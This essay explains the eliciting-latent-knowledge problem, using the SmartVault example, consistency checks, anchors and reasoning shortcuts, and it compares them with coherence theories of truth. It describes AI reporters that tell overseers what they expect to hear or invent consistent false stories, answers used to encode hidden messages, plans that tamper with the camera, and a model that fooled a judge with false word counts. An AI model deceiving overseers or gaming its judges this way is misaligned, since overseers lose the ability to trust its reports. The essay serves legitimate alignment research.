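# Whether truthful reporting is the simplest way to pass many consistency checks

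## Asking an AI about things nobody can check

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. The problem arises wherever a system has better information than its users, or draws better conclusions from the same information. One proposed approach is to ask the system many related questions and check whether its answers are consistent, which people can do even when they cannot tell whether any single answer is right. Some researchers hope that, with enough independent checks, telling the truth becomes the simplest way to pass them all, because true answers are already consistent with each other and keeping false ones consistent takes extra work.

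### A diamond and a camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). It is a building that holds a diamond and many sensors, locks and traps. An AI operates the equipment because the useful combinations are too complicated for a person to work out. People see inside through a camera.

The AI's central part is a predictor, which works out what is going on in order to predict observations. It takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People rate a sample of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video gets the best rating, and carries it out.

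The ratings depend only on what the camera shows. A plan that stops the thief and leaves the diamond on its pedestal gets a good rating, but so does one that lets the diamond disappear while the camera still shows it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the crudest example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief may not have needed to outwit the AI, because a search for highly rated plans may well settle on one that leaves the photograph in place or feeds the camera a false picture. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

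Yet the missing information is somewhere in the model. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it. It would almost have to represent the tampering in some form, since an ordinary theft would leave an empty pedestal on the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer people's questions. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Then they ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about cases where they are not sure.

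The AI need not have a private source of information, though the vault example, which its inventors call a caricature, may suggest otherwise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera picture and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone's software may have much better estimates of the size and distance of the objects around it.

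### Three ways of answering

Good answers on the training cases leave open how the reporter arrives at them.

A **direct translator** puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and so answers honestly. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a long list of positions and what is at each one, while a person thinks in coarser terms, such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position, checks which of the person's descriptions covers it, and answers with that description. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the SmartVault work, the Alignment Research Center identified learning this kind of mapping, from an AI's model of the world to a human's, as the core difficulty.

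A **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and outputs what a person would conclude from them, ignoring anything else the predictor has worked out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train language models on flawed feedback, still uses both terms. Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" to "human simulator" because a machine could grade the answers.

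These two reporters give the same answers on the training cases, where people can see what happened. If the graders make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The problem remains even when the grading is flawless. Friedl and colleagues proved that a training strategy with no preference among equally capable systems may still produce the evaluation simulator, as long as the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training set.

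A **coherent fabrication** is a false account of the world that passes every check applied to it. Christiano and colleagues arrived at this possibility by asking what a dishonest reporter would have to do once people compared its answers across many cases. They call this task the "look consistent game". The account may differ from what a person would have believed unaided, as long as its parts are consistent with one another.

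Three cases show the differences. In the first, a trap stops the thief. In the second, the thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows the camera an undisturbed room. The third is the same as the second, except that the screen later rips and anyone watching the video can tell.

| "Is the diamond still there?" | Trap stops the thief | Screen stays intact | Screen rips |
|---|---|---|---|
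| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporter with a coherent fabrication | Yes | Yes | No, plus an invented reason why this case ended differently |

The human simulator's answers about the two screens are hard to reconcile. The thief did the same things both times, and a screen tearing long after the theft could hardly have affected whether the diamond left the room. A coherent fabrication explains the difference, perhaps by adding that the thief with the intact screen lost his nerve and left empty-handed. People can then ask which door he left by, and the answer has to be consistent with the rest of the story.

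### Checks that need no answer key

A consistency check tests whether several answers fit together, and people can run one without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Whenever the questions stand in a relation P to one another, the right answers must stand in a relation Q. A person only has to be able to recognise P and Q. If P holds and the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

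The simplest check is that the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation must sum to one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error, in which an imagined forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance each of winning the same presidential election. Those chances sum to more than 100 percent, so someone could bet against both forecasts and make money whoever won. A model's answers also vary slightly between runs, so testers of forecasting models have to tolerate small inconsistencies. Paleka and colleagues set their limit at roughly the inconsistency of giving 50 percent to a statement and 60 percent to its negation.

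Another rule is that an event is never more probable than a broader event that includes it. If A implies B, then F(A) ≤ F(B). In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. In the vault, "the diamond is on the pedestal" cannot be more probable than "the diamond is in the building".

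Answers about nearly identical situations should also agree. Chess allows an exact test of this, because swapping the two sides' pieces gives an equivalent position, as does rotating the board when there are no pawns or castling. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated winning chances by as much as 69 percent, which reveals an error even if nobody knows the correct evaluation.

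This check is looser in the vault. A breach of the probability rules proves there is an error, but a mismatch between similar cases is only grounds for suspicion, because small differences sometimes have large effects (a lock may hold one night and give way the next). A person who compares the intact screen with the ripped one still has good reason to ask why the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other.

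A consistency check can prove that there is an error without showing which answer is wrong. The football model's probability may be too high for the final or too low for the group stage.

Passing a consistency check does not by itself prove that an AI's answers are true. A forecaster that gives 50 percent to every statement will always satisfy the negation rule. The human simulator can do nearly as well when the diamond is gone but the screen still shows it in place. It can give 99 percent that the diamond is on the pedestal, 1 percent that it is not, and 99.5 percent that it is somewhere in the building, without breaking any rule of probability.

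### Truth and honesty

An answer is true if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the predictor has worked out. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake so good that the predictor doesn't detect the swap. The direct translator answers that the diamond is still there, which is honest but false. Now suppose the diamond never moved, but the predictor has wrongly inferred a swap. A human simulator relies on the video and answers that the diamond is there, which is true but dishonest.

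*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still make false statements. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer more precisely, as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. They prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed system are the true ones.

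*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, but they show that a system's beliefs can become more accurate without its reports of them becoming more honest.

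The hope is mainly that consistency checks will make the reporter honest. If the predictor has not detected the theft, the reporter has nothing to pass on, and the remedy is a better predictor. The harder case is when the predictor has detected the theft but the reporter's answer omits it.

Honesty has a weakness as a standard because it assumes there is a fact about what the model has worked out. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty is operationally undefined wherever researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. The SmartVault case largely avoids this problem, since a predictor that correctly forecasts the effects of tampering has plainly registered the tampering. For many other questions people want to ask an AI, it is less clear what the model has worked out.

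### What makes a reporter cheap

When two reporters answer every training question equally well, the training score cannot separate them. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty for cost, so that training minimises

error + λ × cost,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the errors are equal, the cheaper reporter wins. That leaves the matter of how to measure cost, and two measures are in use.

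*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a reporter. A reporter that follows one short rule has a smaller description length than one that needs a long list of exceptions.

*Computation* is the work a reporter does to produce an answer. It doesn't depend only on the length of the reporter's program, since a short program can run for years and a very long one can look up a stored answer at once.

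Levin complexity combines a program's length and running time into one score. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives the formula as the length in bits plus the logarithm of the running time. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit to the program.

According to a four-premise argument, honest reporting is the simplest way to pass consistency checks once they are numerous and independent enough. The direct translator needs a dictionary between the predictor's terms and ours, the human simulator needs a model of a person, and a reporter that fabricates coherently needs a story with no inconsistencies. Is the direct translator the simplest reporter that passes all the checks, or is one of its rivals simpler?

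## The argument that truth is the cheapest consistent story

A model that only predicts what people can observe doesn't have to explain its predictions. Paul Christiano based an early version of the hope on this fact in 2020, a year before the SmartVault report. He imagined a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can train and test it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to infer what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its answer if they ask it what that is. Christiano called this kind of information inaccessible.

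A model can answer some questions it was never trained to answer, because they need no extra machinery. The simplest model that predicts tomorrow may also predict next month by running the same simulation for longer. Describing Alice's thoughts does take extra machinery, because the model represents them in its own format and has to turn them into words. If people train the model only on what Alice says, and training favours simple models, that machinery will probably never appear.

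Christiano proposed a test that the bare predictor would fail. Besides predicting correctly, the model would have to give plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts. The bare predictor would need extra machinery either to describe those thoughts honestly or to invent a credible, consistent story about them. Honest reporting seems to need less, because the model already has the facts and only has to translate them, while a storytelling model must make facts up and keep track of them. Christiano immediately raised a counterexample himself, a model that works out which answer its trainers would like best.

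### Preparing for every comparison

Christiano and colleagues later put the argument in terms of computation. An ordinary human simulator processes each input separately. It produces the most convincing answer it can about tonight's video, without checking that it is consistent with the answers it would give about other nights.

The resulting inconsistencies may not be visible in any single answer. Suppose some of the AI's plans involve reading the same spot in the computer's memory repeatedly, which tends to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49 percent chance under such plans. People notice the memory reads but don't realize they matter, so they would give tampering a 1 percent chance. Both the predictor and people give the vault a 1 percent chance of stopping the thief.

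The diamond will then look safe in about half of these cases. In each of those, the human simulator treats a corrupted camera and a working vault as equally likely alternatives, as a person would. Over all the cases, its probabilities average about 25 percent for tampering and 25 percent for a successful defence, but less than 1 percent for both together. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports 49 percent and 1 percent, respectively, with roughly the overlap expected by chance. Someone who tallied the answers could see that the human simulator's two events coincide much less often than chance would predict, for no good reason.

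A dishonest reporter could try to prevent this by considering other inputs before it answers. But if people choose the inputs for comparison at random, the reporter can't predict which ones to consider. A situation with 50 yes-or-no features has 2^50 variants, about a quadrillion, and any two could be compared. The direct translator doesn't need to consider other inputs. It takes each answer from what the predictor has computed about the current input, so its answers are as consistent as the predictor's model of the world. Honest answers might therefore take the least computation.

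Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply at each step, which limits the claims that the verifier can safely accept. If there are two provers who cannot communicate, neither knows what the other has been asked, so in general they cannot work out a consistent false story even in exponential time. Separate runs of a reporter are in a similar position. However, mathematicians design the verifier's questions so that a false claim will probably fail whatever the provers do, and nobody has shown that people's questions about a vault have this property.

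Christiano and colleagues suspected that some dishonest strategy would always pass the checks, but they thought it quite possible that some check would give honest reporting a large computational advantage. They would also have accepted less than full honesty. If the reporter that needed the least computation had to contain a direct translator, even one whose results it sometimes ignored, people might be able to extract the translator, and the hardest step would be done.

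OpenAI researchers have since tested a related idea, using a judge instead of consistency checks. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that finish a task and then write a confession about whether they followed the instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so a model that cheated loses nothing by admitting it. The researchers expect models to confess because "telling the truth is easier than making an elaborate lie". They add that if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward only if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

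One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate anyway, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence for the hope in cases where a judge can confirm a fault once someone points it out. It is much weaker evidence about Alice's thoughts, where the judge could not confirm an honest answer either.

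### Why one lie needs others

The argument assumes that the answers to different questions constrain one another. Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) explains why they often do. Causes and effects connect facts, so a person who lies about one fact may have to lie about the facts connected to it. In his example, a man says he was absent because of a business trip. When someone asks what the trip was about, he invents confidential negotiations with a major client. The questioner then wants to call the man's boss to say thank you, so the man has to claim that the boss is out of the office.

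The man gets into trouble because he didn't anticipate these questions. Stealing a diamond from the vault similarly affects the weight on the pedestal, the state of the locks and the thief's later spending. A reporter that denies the theft has to deny or explain away each of these effects when asked about it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think every lie spreads like this, because many connections are too weak for anyone to use. A penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon (he puts the acceleration at about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared), but no astronomer could tell from looking at the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails.

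The connections are also easy to overestimate. Yudkowsky imagined telling a geologist that a pebble came from a beach and getting caught, because the stone would show signs of its real origin. He returned to the example in *Dark Side Epistemology*, this time with a pebble from a driveway, and reported a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so this lie would pass. A reader of the earlier essay raised a case closer to ELK. If an AI lied about having adopted a goal that would eventually destroy humanity, the reader could see no connected fact that would expose the lie before the AI acted.

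The argument also depends partly on human limitations. A powerful model might predict the question about the boss. It would still need more false answers as the questions multiplied, but a general method for producing them could be little more complex for a thousand questions than for ten. The model could also stay silent, which Yudkowsky grants avoids the risks of lying just as honesty does. People would therefore have to ask questions and insist on specific answers.

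### Harder tasks and fewer models

Another argument concerns the predictor. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons closely resembles the case for consistency checks. Every task constrains how a model can represent the world, so fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few. They add that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which should narrow the set of representations further.

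They tested for convergence by looking at which items each model represents as similar. For each item, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B and calculated

score = (number of neighbours in common) / *k*,

averaged over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Language models also became more similar to vision models as they got better at predicting text, when Huh and colleagues compared captions with the pictures they described. The scores were low, however. The highest was about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

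Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, disputed this evidence by showing that bigger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity by chance alone. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards similar overall structure largely disappeared, but models still tended to agree on which items were neighbours.

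*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even this agreement was coarse. With 1,024 pictures and captions to choose from, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. The two models can organise the same things in different but reasonable ways. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might pick out cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions about the same make.

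In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think neither critique settles the matter. An item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test is stricter, which explains at least part of the fall. They also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend, depending on how researchers choose which layers to compare. On their account, whether overall structure converges remains an open question, but the claim that capable models share broad categories is better supported.

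If AI representations of the world fully converged with a person's, the dictionary between them could be short, and the direct translator would be simple. But two models can represent the diamond's location in the same way while their reporters give different answers about it. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument also holds strictly only when observations lose no information, and the SmartVault's camera loses the information needed to tell whether the diamond is still there.

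The variety of tasks may matter more than their number. According to *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), models can converge on a shared representation if their tasks together cover the underlying structure of the data. The same should hold for consistency checks, since a thousand questions about the pedestal would reveal little about a lie about the door.

### The four premises

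Put together, these arguments support a case with four premises. "The truth" in them means what the predictor has worked out.

1. Enough independent checks leave few surviving stories.
2. The truth is among them.
3. Of the surviving stories, the truth is the cheapest to produce.
4. Training finds the cheapest.

A surviving story is any complete set of answers, true or false, that passes all the checks in use. Checks are independent if their failures have different causes, so fooling one does not help fool the next. The first premise is false if many false stories pass no matter how many checks people add, perhaps because all the checks miss the same errors.

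If consistency checks ruled out every false story, it would hardly matter how simple the truth was. Christiano and colleagues doubt that checks can do this, so the checks mainly have to rule out the simple false stories. A million false stories more complex than the truth could pass without harming the argument, but a single simpler one would defeat it.

The second premise can fail in two ways, even though true statements cannot contradict one another. First, people may build their own mistakes into the checks. In the memory example, a check might penalise reporters whose answers show a negative correlation between tampering and successful defence. A dishonest reporter could then invent a positive correlation and look more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether this flaw ruled out the whole approach. Second, the predictor itself may be inconsistent.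 For instance, an honest report of Leela Chess Zero's evaluations would fail the rotation test.

The third premise compares costs:

cost(truth) < cost(*s*) for every false surviving story *s*.

It is false if even one false story is cheaper. The answer may also differ between description length and computation.

A true account doesn't seem to be simpler than a false one merely because it is true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability shared among the candidates. When the errors were random, the largest models in the main experiment gave it 59 percent. The correct solution had no such advantage when the errors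 all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Its share was then between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

One false rule of a different kind did slightly worse, and Krestnikov could not explain why. The experiment also leaves out the direct translator's main advantage, which is that it can reuse the predictor's work. The models only learned to continue text that contained both kinds of solution.

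The fourth premise is about the training process. Training changes a network in small steps, and each step depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose a reporter learns to imitate people's judgements early on, when there are few checks. As people add checks, training may find a series of small corrections more easily than a switch to direct translation, even if direct translation would be simpler in the end. The premise also fails if training favours one kind of simplicity and the truth is simplest by another. For instance, a penalty on description length would not help if honest reporting saved only computation.

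The two main counterexamples count against different premises. A coherent fabrication counts mainly against the first, because it is a false story that has passed the checks. More independent checks and anchors should help guard against it. Anchors are questions whose right answers people can establish independently of the model. Such a story may also be hard to keep up.

The human simulator mainly threatens the third. An ordinary simulator fails comparisons between inputs, but one that passes the checks also adjusts its answers across cases so that they fit together. Adding checks may do little against it, because people decide what looks consistent and it already has a model of how they decide. It is dangerous because it may be simple. The person it imitates gets no more complex as the predictor grows, while the dictionary needed to translate the predictor may grow too.

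## How many false stories pass the same checks

Suppose people ask a model 20 yes/no questions about the vault. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible sets of answers, and only one is true. At first, people know only how some of the answers are related. "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Is the diamond outside the vault?" must have opposite answers. "Is the door open?" and "Is the alarm circuit broken?" must have the same answer if the door is the only switch in the circuit. Every check in this example requires two answers to be either the same or opposite.

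The first check halves the number of surviving stories. So does each later check that links two questions not already linked through others. After 19 such checks all 20 questions form one group, and two stories survive: the truth and its exact opposite, with every yes changed to no and every no to yes. Reversing both answers in a pair leaves them the same if they were the same and opposite if they were opposite, so the reversed story passes whenever the truth does. A thousand more checks of this kind would remove neither story. (Most would be repeats, since 20 questions make only 190 pairs.)

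One anchor settles the matter. If someone goes to the door and finds it open, that answer determines the other 19 through the links.

Suppose the questions fall into four groups, with no checks between groups. Each group can be right or reversed regardless of the others, so 2^4 = 16 stories pass every check. An anchor in one group reduces them to eight. A second anchor in the same group rules out no more stories, because the first has already settled every answer there. Ruling out all the false stories therefore takes one anchor in each group.

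| Checks that link new questions | Unlinked groups | Surviving stories | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 19 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 19, plus 1,000 others | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first premise, that enough independent checks leave few surviving stories, holds in this example, but the false story that remains is wrong about everything. Whether the checks tie the unverifiable questions to anchors matters much more than how many checks there are.

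Other kinds of check can rule out a story that reverses every true answer. If the diamond must be in exactly one of three rooms, the true answers are one yes and two noes, so reversing them gives two yeses and fails the check. But a story that puts the diamond in a wrong room still passes.

Some checks hold purely because of what the questions mean. They hold in every possible situation, so a true description of any possible situation would pass them. A safe diamond in the vault and a stolen diamond with a faked picture are both possible, so people can't tell them apart using these checks alone, however many they use. They also need facts about how the vault works or what happened in it.

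Some checks are easy to pass without answering the question of interest. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network that must satisfy the rule "if P, then Q" may learn to do so by always denying P, without learning to recognise Q. Likewise, a reporter could pass the check that a diamond on the pedestal must be in the building by always denying that the diamond is on the pedestal. One well-known consistency test for language models is an extreme case, because a theorem shows that any yes/no feature can satisfy it.

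### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI have developed a theory of this kind of counting. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network, which recognises concepts in its input, with logical rules that draw conclusions from those concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. The network predicts whether a camera image contains a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. A fixed rule then stops the car if the network predicts a red light or a pedestrian. People usually train such a system only on the final decisions, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

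A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light will still stop at the right times. It has learned a reasoning shortcut, which means it makes correct decisions using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. The mistake may only matter when someone reuses the network. Suppose an ambulance uses it with an extra rule that allows passing red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

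The formal condition compares the true concepts with the reported ones. Let *g* be the true values of all the concepts in a scene, α(*g*) the values that the network reports, and β the rules that turn concept values into a decision. The network has a shortcut if α changes at least one possible *g* and yet

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that satisfy this equation, minus one for the correct mapping. The formula assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine a single decision.

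The smallest worked case has two bits and a rule that outputs whether they differ. The network gets a picture of 00, 01, 10 or 11 and could read each picture as any of the four, which gives 4^4 = 256 mappings. To keep the rule's output right, it must read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, only two mappings remain, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1, like the reversed story in the 20-question example.

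The number of surviving mappings rises quickly when many combinations of concepts lead to the same decision, because *M* such combinations multiply it by *M*^*M*. In the driving example, seven of the eight combinations of green light, red light and pedestrian mean "stop". This gives 7^7 = 823,543 mappings that always produce the right decision, even if the training data include every combination.

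### What removes the shortcuts

An earlier paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), gave the counting formula and tested several remedies. Its first experiment used three kinds of system, trained on every possible combination of concepts so that gaps in the data could not explain any shortcuts. One task was to say whether three bits had an odd or even sum, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. Among 30 networks of each kind that had learned a task almost perfectly, between 83 and 100 percent had learned a shortcut, depending on the system and the task.

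When the networks had to process each bit or digit separately, none passed the checks with a false story. A network that processes two digits together can replace them with any pair that has the same sum. One that processes each digit alone must give a 4 the same value wherever it appears, and sums such as 4 + 4 = 8 determine that value. With three bits, even flipping every bit fails, because it changes whether their sum is odd.

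Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data had gaps. In another test, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, were between 85 and 99 out of 100 for the sums but less than 1 for the digits. The networks could swap the meanings of the even and odd digits and still get every sum in the training data right.

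A system called DeepProbLog recognised digits far better when it learned two tasks together. It scored 0.0 when it learned only the digits' sums, 37.6 when it learned only their products, and 99.8 when it learned both.

Some extra checks rule out many more false readings than others. Suppose two digits add up to 9. Ten ordered pairs fit, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. Learning that the first digit is smaller leaves five pairs. Learning instead that the product is 20 leaves only two, 4 and 5 in either order. Both facts together leave one pair.

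Concept labels, which serve as anchors, were less successful on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. They raised DeepProbLog's score for the concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for the driving decisions from 71.4 to 68.2. An anchor helps only if people have established the right answer. Part of the trouble here was that the labels marked the necessary concepts as absent in many scenes where turning left was correct.

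Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) later examined how many anchors such systems need in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. One example has four pictures, showing 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last digits must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. If a network uses each digit once, eight readings satisfy both rules. Anchoring the second picture to 1 leaves two readings, because the first and last digits can still be swapped. A second anchor, on the first picture, leaves only the correct reading.

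Even when the checks link everything together, more than one reading can pass. Suppose three pictures show 0, 1 and 2, and each digit must be one step after the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The readings 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all pass. A search for pairs of digits that could be swapped would miss the two false readings, because swapping any two digits breaks a rule. Anchoring any one picture to its correct digit rules out both.

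Richer checks can sometimes work without an anchor in every group. Suppose the only checks on the digits 2, 3 and 4 are the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, while other rules have already identified 0 and 1. If the network must use each digit from 0 to 4 once, only the correct reading works. Without that requirement, it could also read the three digits as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

People may not be able to tell how many false readings pass the checks. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether any do is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Counting them is at least as hard. But for systems with up to 21 concepts, a search that stopped after 10,000 readings took about half a second.

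Takemura and colleagues also added anchors one at a time until no shortcut was left. The tasks with handwritten digits needed one or two. A driving task with 21 concepts needed 21, so the rules did not reduce the number needed. That count may be too high, because the method doesn't guarantee the smallest number and they used only a few artificial scenes in place of the full training data. Still, rules that connect the concepts to a driving decision can leave the concepts almost entirely undetermined.

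Marconato and colleagues' survey also describes a method, called bears, for finding where anchors would be most useful. It trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. All the networks make good decisions, but they represent the concepts that the rules don't determine differently from one another. People can then label those concepts first. Five to ten networks were enough in practice.

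Nobody has shown that the theory covers large language models. The theory deals with systems that first extract concepts and then reason from them, and the survey leaves open whether language models have the same kind of shortcuts. The survey gives some reason to hope that they avoid them, since training on huge amounts of varied data resembles learning many tasks at once. But it also cites work in which language models invented symbols and wrote programs with them that solved their tasks accurately, even though the symbols did not match what they were supposed to describe.

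### Facts that observation leaves open

People could remove the shortcuts in these examples by labelling some digits or driving scenes. ELK is harder because nobody can label the answers to the important questions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), which reviewed 197 proposed solutions, describes how a reporter could exploit the missing labels.

One family of proposals rewards a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state, in the hope that true answers will be the most useful. But the reporter could use its answers as a code, choosing yes or no to send the second AI a bit of information whenever people don't know which answer is right. Consistency checks make this harder, because the reporter can no longer choose each answer separately.

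Consistency checks don't help with facts that have no connection to the other answers, such as the Alignment Research Center's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Among the 20 questions, these form a group without an anchor. People who want to know about the vault can avoid the problem by not asking about the moon.

Tampering creates the same freedom in questions that people do need to ask. The camera picture normally anchors the diamond's location, but only if the camera is working properly. When tampering is possible, whether it has happened is also an open question. A picture of the diamond on its pedestal then fits three stories: the camera is working and the diamond is there, someone has tampered with the camera but the diamond is there, or someone has tampered with the camera and the diamond is gone. The picture rules out only the combination of a working camera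 and a missing diamond.

Adding sensors does not entirely solve this. Suppose ten sensors all report that the diamond is safe, and someone may have tampered with any of them. If the diamond is safe, each sensor may or may not have been tampered with, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 stories. If the diamond is gone, all ten must be reporting falsely, which gives one more. Only one of the 1,025 stories is bad, but that doesn't make it improbable, because the AI's search for plans that look good could produce it, as it could with one camera.

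To fill in such facts, a reporter must choose a complete world that fits the observations. To send a message, it must also encode the message in that choice. The Alignment Research Center thought this might take too much computation in general and treated the cases where it is feasible as an additional pessimistic assumption. The task is easier without a message, because the reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any world that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would be consistent with each other and with the video, and they would differ between cases that look identical on camera, as honest answers do.

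Comparing several reporters, as BEARS compares several networks, would reveal that more than one story passes the checks if the reporters gave different stories, but not if training led them all to the same false one. The Alignment Research Center made this objection to proposals that keep only the reporters that agree with one another.

### The same objection in philosophy

The coherence theory of truth holds that a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of statements. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that false statements can belong to coherent systems too. In his example, someone could build a coherent system around the statement that Bishop Stubbs, a historian who died of natural causes, was hanged for murder. Russell added in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that a novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fitted everything we know but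 was quite different from the real one.

Moritz Schlick, a founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, made the same point in 1934. He argued that if coherence were enough for truth, a fairy tale without contradictions would be as true as a history book or a chemistry textbook.

Carl Hempel replied in 1935 that we can single out one system by the historical fact that scientists accept it. This picks the textbook over the fairy tale. But it would be a disastrous standard for an AI in the vault example, because a reporter that met it would be a human simulator, telling people what they already accept or would come to accept.

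Brand Blanshard, who defended the coherence theory in *The Nature of Thought* (1939), held that a true system must take in the whole of experience as well as be free from contradiction, and he thought that only one system could do so. The story that Stubbs was hanged would then have to fit the parish records, the newspapers and the memories of everyone who knew him. This reply works well against careless inventions, but less well against Russell's novelist, whose false past already fits everything on record, or against a thief who has left the camera picture intact.

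Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) gives observation an explicit role in a coherence theory. We have many beliefs that we did not infer from anything, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour required a coherent system to treat a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs as reliable. Someone who makes up a fairy tale therefore can't ignore them, and new ones keep arriving that may conflict with the tale. BonJour later gave up the theory, but his requirement describes well what consistency checks need.

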